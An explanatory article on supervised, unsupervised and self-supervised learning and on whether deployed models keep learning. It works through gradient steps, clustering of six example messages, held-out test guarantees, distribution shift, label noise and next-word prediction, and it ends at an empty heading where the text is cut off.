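# Supervised and unsupervised learning, and whether deployed models keep learning

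## Two separate questions: what a model learns from, and when it learns

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. A spam filter built this way starts as a formula with adjustable numbers. A training procedure uses thousands of old emails to set the numbers so that the formula separates spam from other email. Textbooks sort machine learning methods by the data they use. In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label that gives the correct answer, such as "spam" or "not spam". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the procedure looks for structure among them, such as groups of customers who buy similar things. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, which are scores for outputs that don't specify what the right output would have been.

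Whether learning is supervised or unsupervised depends on where the training signal comes from, not on when the learning happens. Some programs finish learning before anyone uses them, while others keep adjusting their parameters throughout their use. People who confuse the two questions may misjudge how well an earlier test result describes the program they are using now.

### One step of training

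In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The output depends on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have billions of weights, but the smallest possible model has just one, which is enough to show how training works.

Let the model multiply its input x by a single weight w, so that its prediction is wx. At the start w = 0.5. The training example has the input x = 2 and the target 3, the value that the prediction ought to have. The model predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low. Training needs a single number for how bad that is, and this number is the loss. A common choice is the square of the error:

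loss = (wx − target)² = (1 − 3)² = 4

Next comes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as w changes. For the squared loss, calculus gives

gradient = 2 × (wx − target) × x = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8

The minus sign means that the loss falls when w rises. A gradient step moves w against the slope, and a small factor, the learning rate, sets how far. With a learning rate of 0.05,

new w = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

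The model now predicts 1.8, and the loss is 1.44. A second step on the same example takes w to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. Further steps bring w closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly 3. The learning rate has to be small. At 0.25, the first step would move w to 2.5 and the prediction to 5, so the loss would still be 4, with the prediction too high instead of too low. Training a large model repeats this arithmetic many times, for all the weights at once, over batches of examples.

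At some point the developer stops training and saves the weights. This saved copy is called a checkpoint. Suppose the developer stops after the first step, saves w = 0.9 and puts the model into use, a phase called inference. An input of 2 now gives 1.8, and an input of 10 gives 9. Inference only multiplies the input by w. It doesn't compute a loss or a gradient, or take another step, so w stays at 0.9 however many inputs the model receives. A model whose weights stay fixed in this way is called frozen, and this one will keep giving the same wrong answer for x = 2.

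Suppose the operator now leaves the training procedure switched on, which is called online learning. A user supplies a case with x = 1 and target 0. The model predicts 0.9, the gradient is 1.8, and the step lowers w to 0.81. The next person who enters 2 gets 1.62 instead of the earlier 1.8, because another user supplied data about a different input.

Between training and use, a model normally goes through evaluation, in which testers measure what a checkpoint does on inputs it did not train on, and release, which makes it available to users. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating language models after they ship, lists what a released checkpoint gathers over its life: a benchmark report, a review by testers who deliberately attack it, integration tests and, increasingly, outside approval. All of these apply to one specific set of weights. A single gradient step changes the weights,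 so none of them strictly applies to the new version, although the difference in behaviour may be too small to notice.

### The model and the system around it

Users rarely use a model by itself. A chatbot also contains standing instructions from the operator, saved notes about the user, tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests and answers. The deployed system is the model together with these other parts.

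Writers on AI policy do not always distinguish models from systems. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how they use the terms. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and found the boundary between the two often unclear. They propose narrow definitions. A model consists of trained parameters and their architecture (the exact plan of the computation that applies them). A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. In the example above, the model is the number 0.9 and the operation "multiply", while the box where the user types x is part of the system.

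Under the proposal, a chatbot's model includes its weights and any adapter (a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to a finished model). It does not include the standing instructions, the documents that the system looks up, or the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Filters are harder to classify because some follow fixed rules and others contain trained weights.

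This fits existing law reasonably well. Sun and colleagues point out that under the EU AI Act, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also treats a model as a component of an information system.

Sun and colleagues based their proposal on three conditions from a 2024 memorandum of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. A part belongs to the model if the system needs it for inference, its parameters change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. They then simplified the list and dropped the last condition. They were right to drop it, because otherwise a program that adjusts its weights every hour would hardly count as containing a model, and whether a deployed model can keep learning would be settled by definition when it ought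 to stay an open question.

Developers' documents have moved towards describing the whole system rather than the model alone. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the older label for Gemini 3 Pro but described safety filters in the document. Readers should therefore check whether the tests were run on the model or the system, because an operator can change the system considerably without changing the model's weights.

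How easily an operator can undo a change also depends on where it is stored. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that an operator can delete a harmful document that a system looks up, but that nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is a little too pessimistic, because an operator who has kept an earlier checkpoint can return to it, although the model then loses everything it has learned since.

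### Four combinations

In the gradient step, the source of the signal and the time of learning are independent. The target was 3, and the step to 0.9 would have been the same whether that number came from a person, an instrument, or the next entry in a series of measurements. The rule also works equally well in a laboratory before release and on a server that is answering customers. Both kinds of data can therefore be used at either time, and real systems exist for all four combinations.

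| | Weights frozen in use | Weights updated in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns from labels** | X-ray classifier: trains on images that radiologists have marked, then ships in a locked version | Advertising click predictor: each advertisement shown soon yields a label, click or no click, and training continues |
| **Learns without human labels** | Base language model: trains to predict the next word of existing text, then serves users from a fixed checkpoint | Network monitor: keeps re-estimating what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it |

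The *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The medical AI products that the agency had cleared by then were typically locked. Zagoudis (2019) names two of them: IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, and Viz.AI Contact, which checks CT scans for signs of stroke. Only the manufacturer could modify their algorithms, and it had to verify each change manually. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, still described the AI devices on the market as locked when it covered the agency's final guidance of December 2024 on changes after authorisation. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined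 Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer sets out certain later changes in advance, and the agency reviews them along with the device.

Like the X-ray classifier, the click predictor learns from labels, but no expert writes them. Each label comes from the user's next action, so it costs almost nothing and arrives within minutes. Tastes and advertisements change quickly, so an operator has good reason to keep training on the newest data.

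A base language model has learned only to continue text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Its training targets come from the text itself. The model does not change after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the current generation of language models as largely static, and gives as a technical reason that a model often gets worse at old tasks when its weights keep changing to learn new ones.

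The network monitor can use the same arithmetic as the one-weight model. Suppose it stores one number, an estimate of normal traffic, which is currently 100 megabytes a minute, and the next minute brings 140. If the monitor uses that observation as the target, with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.05, its estimate moves to 104. This update uses no label for whether the traffic was harmless. If traffic rises slowly for months, the estimate rises too, and a volume that would have triggered an alarm in January no longer does in June.

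In machine learning, "unsupervised" means that the training data have no labels. Engineers may or may not be watching an unsupervised system, and its weights may or may not change after release, as the base language model and the network monitor together show. People often think the word means that a system goes on learning by itself after release, which is a natural mistake because in everyday English an unsupervised child is one nobody is watching. The base model learned without labels but is frozen, while the click predictor keeps changing even though every example it learns from has a label.

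The table shows only the ends of the time scale. The OECD's *What is AI?*, an explainer on the organisation's definition of AI, notes that developers may train a system once, periodically or continually. The FDA also describes a spectrum, and it distinguishes learning, in which an algorithm works out a change from new cases, from updating, in which the new version goes into service. In a common arrangement that the table leaves out, a company collects user data one month, trains a new version on it separately from the version in use, then tests the new version and releases it the next month. The system as a whole learns from its use, although no version learns while people are using it.

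### Behavioural drift

Behavioural drift here means the difference between what a deployed system does now and what it did when its testers evaluated it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the effects of silent updates, in which the provider of a hosted language model changes the service without announcing a new version and a customer's software stops working as before. Silent updates are one of several causes of drift, and the wider definition has the advantage of covering frozen models too.

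The most obvious source is a change in the weights, which may happen step by step, as in the network monitor, or all at once, when a provider swaps checkpoints. For systems that keep adapting, the OECD concludes that an assurance would have to cover all future versions under all the data that might come in, which is much harder than assuring a static system.

A model's inputs can change while its weights stay fixed. A hospital buys a new scanner, and the locked classifier receives images with a contrast that its testers never tried. The classifier computes the same function as before, but nobody has measured how well it performs on these images. The rest of the system can change too, as when an operator rewrites the standing instructions, adds a tool or loosens a filter. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, object to assessing AI systems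 as frozen artefacts at release. They observe, in a description that fits chatbots better than online advertising, that memory features and learning from the text of a conversation are already in wide use, whereas changing the weights after deployment is still under research.

An operator can tell these causes apart, up to a point, by running the old test again. If only the inputs from users have changed, the system will answer the old test questions as it did before. If the answers differ, the operator can put the same questions to the bare model, without instructions or tools, and compare the results with those of the saved checkpoint. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently even when its weights have not changed, so it does not meet the FDA's definition of a locked algorithm. The operator therefore has to compare rates over many runs. Customers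 of a hosted service usually cannot make this comparison because they have no access to the bare model.

*GardenBench* (2026) is a small, cheap test for tracking the scores of released language models day by day. In a trial run in July 2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly from one day to the next, and two days later OpenAI announced that it had made changes to the model after deployment. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Scores on a short test vary by chance, and a score alone cannot show whether a change came from new weights, new instructions or luck.

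A system can also become less accurate without drifting. If a bank's customers find new ways to commit fraud that look exactly like honest payments in the records, a frozen fraud detector will keep passing those records as it did in the test, even though the right answer for some of them has changed.

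## Learning from labelled data and learning from unlabelled data

In supervised learning, the training data are n pairs of an input x and a label y. The procedure looks for the weights that make this number as small as possible, where f(x) is the model's output:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

For predicting quantities, the loss is often the squared error from the one-weight example. For sorting things into classes, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. (Gradient training needs a smoother substitute, because a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope.)

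Developers care less about this average than about the expected loss on new pairs from the same source. The training average is usually lower than that expected loss, because the procedure chose the weights to fit the training pairs. A model with enough weights can memorise every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do badly on new inputs, a problem called overfitting.

Unsupervised learning has only the inputs x₁ to xₙ. With no y to compare against, the loss has to measure how well the model describes x itself. In a common version, the model gives every possible input a probability p(x), and training makes the inputs that actually occurred as probable as possible. That means minimising

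average loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + … + log p(xₙ)]

The same formula measures compression. Under the best possible code, an event with probability 1/2 takes one bit to record and an event with probability 1/8 takes three. With logarithms to base 2, the average loss is therefore the number of bits per input needed to store the data using the model. Training a base language model to predict the next word minimises a loss of this kind.

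Supervised learning estimates P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, while unsupervised learning estimates P(x), the probability of the input itself. Some unsupervised methods, such as clustering, use a cruder loss. Clustering sorts inputs into groups, often replacing each input with the centre of its group and using the squared distance between the two as the loss. This is still a form of compression, since a few centres and a list of group numbers take up less space than the full data.

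### With and without a teacher

Early writers on learning machines spoke of a teacher, who was often a person operating the machine. Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, as a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", though his later definitions were more restrained.

In the simplest perceptrons that Rosenblatt (1962) analysed, a pattern of light activates some of the machine's units. Each active unit adds the value of its connection to a sum, and the machine responds +1 or −1 according to the sum's sign. Training raises or lowers the values of the active connections, and Rosenblatt's training procedures differ in what decides the direction. In "spontaneous learning", the machine's own response decides it, so answering +1 to a pattern strengthens the machine's tendency to give that answer again. This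 requires no information about the right answer. In "forced learning", a classification chosen beforehand by the experimenter decides the direction, whatever the machine answered. Under error correction, the values change only after a wrong answer. The gradient step on the one-weight model is similar, because it shrinks to zero as the prediction reaches the target.

Rosenblatt used "reinforcement" for all of these changes, so his term is wider than today's reinforcement learning. An automatic device could apply the changes, but in experiments with physical machines a human operator generally did. By the mid-1960s engineers were writing about "learning without a teacher", and Nagy's *State of the art in pattern recognition* (1968) listed "clustering and nonsupervised learning" among the field's techniques. The modern term is the title of a 1989 paper, *Unsupervised Learning*, which argues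 that the brain can use sensory information that arrives without rewards or punishments because sensory messages are redundant. Some of them tend to occur together, and a brain can learn about its surroundings from their averages, variances and covariances.

In all these texts, learning without a teacher means learning without a source of right answers or rewards. Rosenblatt's mathematics shows where the groups come from in that case. A change the machine makes for one pattern carries over to another in proportion to the share of units that respond to both, so patterns with many units in common tend towards the same response. Which patterns have units in common depends on the wiring, which the engineer chose.

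### Six messages

An invented data set of six messages illustrates the same point with numbers. Three of the messages are spam, and only those three have two links.

| Message | Length (hundreds of words) | Links | Label | Cluster, length in hundreds | Cluster, length in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | not spam | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | spam | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | not spam | 1 | 1 |
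| D | 9 | 2 | spam | 2 | 2 |
| E | 9 | 0 | not spam | 2 | 1 |
| F | 10 | 2 | spam | 2 | 2 |

A simple supervised procedure tries every cut-off on length and every cut-off on number of links, then keeps the rule with the fewest errors. The best rule on length, "spam if longer than 500 words", gets four of the six right. The rule "spam if there is more than one link" gets all six right, so the procedure keeps it. Measuring length in hundreds or thousands of words makes no difference, because a cut-off at 5 hundred words is the same rule as a cut-off at 0.5 thousand words.

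Without the labels, two-means clustering can still divide the messages into two groups. It looks for the division with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares, which is the total squared distance of the messages from the centres of their groups. The procedure starts with an initial division and computes the centre of each group. It then moves every message to the group with the nearer centre, recomputes the centres, and repeats until no message moves.

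With length in hundreds of words, it puts the short messages A, B and C in one group and the long messages D, E and F in the other. The sum of squares is 6.67. Grouping by links, which would match the labels, gives 86.67. Every other division also gives more than 6.67, because any group that contains both a short and a long message adds at least 7²/2 = 24.5 on length alone. The clusters have no names, so somebody has to decide which one is spam. Calling the long messages spam gets four of six right, and calling the short ones spam gets two.

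Starting from the correct grouping doesn't help. If the procedure begins with the spam messages in one group and the rest in the other, the centres are at (6.67, 2) and (4, 0). Message B has a squared distance of 32.1 from its own group's centre and 13 from the other, so the procedure moves it to the other group. It moves E the opposite way for the same reason. After one round, the groups separate short messages from long ones instead of spam from the rest.

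Changing the unit of length to thousands of words makes every difference in length a tenth of what it was, and every squared difference a hundredth. Grouping by links then gives a sum of squares of 0.87, against 5.35 for grouping by length, so the clusters now separate messages by links and match the labels on all six. The two groupings have equal sums of squares when the unit is exactly 400 words.

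Statisticians often avoid arbitrary units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. Here the result is almost a tie, with grouping by links scoring 5.34 and grouping by length 5.42, where lower is better. If message F had 900 words instead of 1,000, the same calculation would favour length, by 5.38 to 5.45. The choice of method can also matter. With a unit of 390 words, two-means groups the messages by length, while a similar method that adds up plain differences from the group medians, instead of squared distances, groups them by links.

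Each of these clusterings is valid. Someone who wanted to sort messages by reading time, for example, would prefer the division by length. Without labels, what counts as structure depends on the features, scale and method, which an engineer chooses before the procedure starts.

Supervised methods also depend on such choices. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new message the label of the closest labelled one. If an engineer leaves out each of the six messages in turn and classifies it from the other five, this method gets four right when length is measured in hundreds and all six right when it is measured in thousands. The engineer can use these scores to pick the better scale, but nothing in the unlabelled list favours either one.

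### Two impossibility theorems

The six messages might only show that two-means is a poor method. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved something more general. He considered any rule that takes the distances between a set of points and returns a division of the points into groups, and he set out three properties that such a rule ought to have:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number, as in a change from kilometres to miles, leaves the groups unchanged.
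- Richness: for every possible division of the points there are some distances for which the rule returns it.
- Consistency: if distances inside the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the rule returns the same groups as before.

No rule has all three properties, because together they lead to a contradiction. By richness, there is a set of distances, S, for which the rule puts every point in its own group, and another, T, for which it puts all the points in one group. Multiplying the distances in T by a large enough number makes each one exceed the corresponding distance in S, and by scale invariance the rule still returns one group. But increasing the distances in S can produce these same enlarged distances. Since every point is its own group under S, all the distances that increase are between groups, so by consistency the rule must keep every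 point separate, which contradicts the earlier result of one group.

Kleinberg's scale invariance is too weak to cover the example of the six messages. It covers only changes that multiply all distances by the same factor, whereas changing the unit for length alone changes which messages are close together. Two-means is scale-invariant in his sense, but it fails richness because it always returns two groups.

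Consistency is the easiest of the properties to dispute. Suppose six villages are far enough apart that each counts as its own group, and three of them are then moved a thousand kilometres east. If every distance has grown or stayed the same, consistency still requires six groups, although most people would now see two. Later theorists therefore required consistency only when the suitable number of groups, as judged by a cost function, stays the same. This weaker condition removes the contradiction. Single linkage, which keeps joining the two closest groups, meets the revised conditions, and so does k-means (two-means with any number of groups) on data that fall into clear clusters. In practice someone has to choose the cost function, so the theorem rules out a universal clustering rule but allows many rules that suit a particular purpose.

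A similar problem arises in learning disentangled representations, a more ambitious kind of unsupervised learning. A picture of a car depends on a few factors, such as the car's colour and the camera angle. A disentangled representation describes the picture with a short list of numbers, each of which follows one factor. Many researchers hoped to learn such representations from pictures alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data.

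The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent and follow the standard bell curve, but each mixes both z factors. If z₁ rises by 1 and z₂ stays the same, u₁ and u₂ both rise by about 0.71. Any program that draws pictures from z₁ and z₂ has an equivalent that starts from u₁ and u₂, reverses the formulas to recover the z values, and draws the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learning procedure that receives only the pictures therefore cannot determine which program produced them. If its numbers follow the z factors one by one, they are entangled with respect to the u factors, and vice versa.

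The theorem extends this to every set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, including evenly spread ones for which a simple rotation doesn't work. There are always infinitely many alternative descriptions in which every new variable depends on every old one. Locatello and colleagues assumed that the factors are independent; they expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it. The theorem doesn't affect the estimation of P(x), since both programs assign the same probabilities to the same pictures and would compress them equally well. But nobody can tell from the pictures alone which description has the factors that a person would name.

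Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, since real data might have helpful structure not covered by the theorem. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of the setting meant to encourage disentanglement, 50 random seeds (starting values for the random choices in training) and seven data sets. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

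They then tried to find good settings without using labels from the new task. When the data set and the score stayed the same, settings that had scored best with one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too.

These experiments have limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The researchers fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with others, and most of the data sets were toy-like pictures of simple objects. The results also cover only six methods from the late 2010s. The theorem will not become outdated as methods change, but its assumptions exclude several situations. Older results show that a procedure can recover independent signals that mix linearly and do not follow a bell curve, as when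 two microphones each pick up two voices. Locatello and colleagues recommended supplementing the inputs with the order of frames in a video, interaction with the environment, or weak labels, such as the information that certain pictures share a factor.

### Judging a result without labels

A developer can measure how well a model describes inputs it did not train on without using labels. The developer sets some inputs aside, trains on the rest and computes the average loss on the reserved ones. This is a fair test of compression, but it is much less informative about whether the groups or factors the model finds are useful.

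Even as a measure of fit, a low loss on the training data can be misleading. If two-means is generalised to use six groups for six messages, the sum of squares falls to zero simply because each message is its own group. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed a way to penalise extra groups. A sender encodes all the measurements as one message, first describing the typical member of each class, then giving each object's class and its deviation from the typical member. Adding classes makes the deviations shorter to send, but every class needs its own description. The best classification is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

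This also removes the problem with units. Wallace and Boulton's formula for measurements such as length uses only ratios of lengths, such as the spread within a class relative to the precision of the instrument. Changing the unit from hundreds of words to thousands changes both values but not their ratio. But somebody still has to choose the features and state how precise the measurements are. Wallace and Boulton also assumed that measurements within a class are uncorrelated and that continuous ones follow a bell curve. With other assumptions, other classes could produce the shortest message.

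Wallace and Boulton wanted a criterion because existing methods gave significantly different classifications, and users had to pick whichever turned out most useful. Yet as evidence that their own program worked, they cited its good agreement with conventional taxonomy, the classes biologists had already drawn up. Researchers still commonly test a procedure by comparing its results with labels it did not receive, as in the score of four out of six for the short and long messages.

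Research on disentanglement relies on labels in the same way. All six scores used in the experiments by Locatello and colleagues require either many labels for the true factors or full knowledge of how the data was generated. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reproduces its inputs, showed no clear pattern of agreement with those scores. Five of the six scores were correlated with each other, to a degree that varied across data sets. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, found that the scores do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

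Another approach is to test the result on a later task. If the clusters help a shop predict what customers will buy, the shop has a reason to keep them, whatever their sum of squares. Locatello and colleagues tested one claim of this kind, that disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000 and found no reliable advantage for representations with higher disentanglement scores. They cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled, so the benefit might still exist for models that are.

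### What a held-out test certifies

Labels allow a more precise claim about new cases. A developer trains a classifier on some labelled examples and keeps others back. The held-out test set then gives an estimate of the error rate, and a standard theorem, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far off that estimate is likely to be. For n independent test cases and any margin ε,

P(measured and true error rates differ by at least ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

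To be right at least 95% of the time, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

With 1,000 cases, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043. If a spam filter misclassifies 80 of 1,000 test messages, its measured error rate is 8%, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is between 3.7% and 12.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, because it shrinks with the square root of n. With six cases, the margin would be 55 percentage points, so a score of six out of six would be very weak evidence, even on fresh messages.

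The inequality doesn't depend on how the model works or how many weights it has, so it is useful for large models that nobody can inspect line by line. It also holds for every possible error rate, which makes its margin wide. For a measured error rate near 8%, the usual approximation based on the bell curve gives a narrower margin of about 1.7 points.

The guarantee holds only if the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases, the developer settles on the model before looking at the results, and the model doesn't change after the test. If the developer tries 20 models on the same 1,000 cases and releases the one with the fewest errors, that model's low error count may be partly luck. A guarantee that covers all 20 models at once needs a margin of 5.8 points.

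The certified number is an average over all cases, so it can hide a bad result for a small group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test messages are in Welsh. A filter could do badly on them without much effect on the overall score. Testing the Welsh messages separately may not reveal the problem either, because with only 50 cases the margin for their error rate is about 19 points.

### How new cases can differ from the test

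In a distribution shift, new cases stop resembling the test cases. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift by which part of the relation between x and y has changed. Each kind affects the error rate differently and needs a different check.

A shift in the inputs changes P(x) but not P(y|x). Suppose a spam filter makes errors on 2% of short messages and 20% of long ones. In the test, 90% of messages were short, so the overall error rate was 3.8%. A law firm then buys the filter, and half of its messages are long. The error rate rises to 11%, even though the correct label for any given message and the filter's answer to it have not changed. The firm can detect this kind of shift without labels by comparing the lengths of its messages with those in the test set.

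A shift in label frequencies changes P(y), while the messages within each class look the same. Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate messages. If half of all messages are spam, its error rate is 6%. If spam then falls to a tenth of the traffic, the error rate falls to 2.8%. Someone who looks only at the error rate would conclude that the filter has improved, but legitimate messages now make up one in six of those it flags, compared with about one in 46 before.

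The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same x now has a different correct label. For example, a user loses interest in a shop's weekly offers and begins to regard them as spam. The messages have not changed, so P(x) is the same as before, and no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the change. The operator needs new labels, for instance from a button for reporting spam.

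Real changes usually combine the three. When spammers learn to imitate delivery notices, the mix of inputs changes, and so does the chance that a message about a parcel is spam. Without labels, the operator may notice the extra parcel messages but cannot tell how many of the filter's answers are now wrong.

### Wrong and biased labels

All the conditions for Hoeffding's inequality can hold and the result can still mislead, because the test measures agreement with the labels. Suppose the people who label messages for a two-way spam test make random slips in 10% of cases, unrelated to the content. A perfect filter would then appear to have an error rate of 10%. More generally, with a true error rate e and a slip rate s, the expected measured rate is

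measured rate = s + e × (1 − 2s)

A filter with a true error rate of 5% would show 14%. Such slips make any filter with a true error rate below one half look worse than it is. But as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, they do not change which filter has the lowest expected error rate, so a developer with enough test cases could still pick the best one. Training can also work despite random slips if there is enough data and the developer prevents the model from memorising them.

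Systematic errors are harder to deal with. If the people labelling the six messages believe that long messages are spam, they will mark D, E and F as spam and A, B and C as legitimate. A supervised procedure will then keep the rule on length, which agrees with all six labels but classifies only four messages correctly. The rule on links is correct, but it agrees with only four of the labels, so the procedure rejects it. More messages labelled by the same people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong rule, as would a held-out test that they had also labelled.

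Labels that are not written by hand can have the same fault. A click on an advertisement may reflect interest, curiosity or an accident, so a model can predict clicks very well and still be a poor guide to what people want to buy. A bank that trains a model on repaid and unpaid loans has no labels for the applicants it turned away. If it once rejected good borrowers from some district, its records contain few examples that could correct the mistake. To find errors of this kind, the developer needs a second source of labels without the same fault, such as a different group of annotators or a small sample of loans granted at random.

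## Self-supervision and reward: how language models are trained

A base language model trains on unlabelled text, but every prediction has a right answer in that text, so this training doesn't fit cleanly into either supervised or unsupervised learning. Training with rewards doesn't fit either definition. Chatbot developers train with targets taken from text, with rewards and with ordinary labels.

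### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "word" here covers both. Given the beginning of a text, the model computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. The target is the word that actually comes next. The sentence "The dog chased the cat" supplies four training examples. The target is "dog" after "The", "chased" after "The dog", and so on.

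The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word:

loss = −ln p(actual next word)

The loss is 0 if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 1, 1.39 if it gave 0.25, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. Suppose that after "The dog chased the" a model gives "ball" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" and "car" 0.25 each, and the text continues with "cat". The model computes these probabilities by taking the exponential of each word's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the loss for a word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the actual next word, so it is 0.5 for "ball", 0.25 for "car" and −0.75 for "cat". If a training step with a learning rate of 1 changed the scores directly, the probability of "cat" would rise to 0.52 and that of "ball" would fall to 0.30. In a real model the scores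 depend on shared weights, so the step also changes the predictions for other texts.

"Ball" was also a reasonable prediction, because the target is only what one author happened to write. If "ball" follows these four words half the time and each of the other two follows a quarter of the time, the model's original probabilities were the best possible, and the average loss cannot fall below 1.04. In the one-weight example, by contrast, training could bring the loss as close to zero as the developer liked.

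Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of the whole text:

p(text) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so minimising the total next-word loss maximises the probability of the whole text. This total is the unsupervised loss based on P(x). But each factor after the first has the supervised form P(y|x), where y is the next word and x is now the words before it.

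Other tasks of this kind hide a different part of the data. LeCun and Misra, in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), give the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna", which a model can complete well only if it has learned something about which animals hunt which. This method suits words because a model can give every possible word a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Some image methods therefore train a network to give similar descriptions of two distorted copies of the same photograph. If the distortions the engineer chooses alter the colours, the network will tend to ignore colour.

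### The dispute over the name

Some people call next-word prediction unsupervised because nobody labels the text. Others call it supervised because they see the model as a classifier, with the vocabulary as its classes and a known correct class for every prediction.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, gives an example that fits both supervised and unsupervised learning. A training text consists of the instruction "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation. A supervised translation system calculates its loss on the French words only, while a language model calculates it on all the words. A model that predicts every word as well as possible therefore also predicts the French words as well as possible. In preliminary experiments, however, learning this way was much slower than explicit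 supervision.

Ordinary web pages contain such pairs. The GPT-2 training data included a news article that quoted a politician's French sentence and then translated it, so the journalist had unintentionally supplied a label. People also selected the data. The researchers kept only pages linked from the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from its users, which left about 8 million documents.

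OpenAI's first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), used a third term for its method, semi-supervised. Semi-supervised learning combines a small set of labelled examples with a larger set of unlabelled ones. A developer might train a spam filter on 100 labelled messages, let it label the new messages it is most confident about, and then train it again on both. This works only if similar messages usually have the same label. Among the six messages, with length measured in hundreds of words, similar ones often have different labels, so the filter could spread its own mistakes.

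Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books, a step they called "unsupervised pre-training", and then fine-tuned it on labelled tasks. During fine-tuning, they added the next-word loss, at half weight, to the loss on the labels, so each gradient step used both the text itself and the labels from human annotators.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" in a new version of a 2016 talk, according to the AI news site Synced (2019). The original talk compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning was the bulk, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. He preferred the new name because the algorithms are "really akin to supervised learning", as TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020) quotes him. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a post on a model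 that predicts pixels, still used the phrase "unsupervised and self-supervised learning" for any learning without human labels.

By 2021 LeCun and Misra were arguing that the term "unsupervised" is misleading because self-supervised training uses far more feedback than standard supervised learning. In a lecture, LeCun (2022) estimated this feedback at a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in self-supervised learning. The last figure is for predicting video. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most 15.6 bits, and a full passage of 1,024 tokens carries at most about 16,000. Text still provides a target at every position without human labelling, but the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the feedback is.

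Both sides describe the same loss, so they disagree only about the name. "Self-supervised" is the better term because the target comes from the data itself.

### A score instead of an answer

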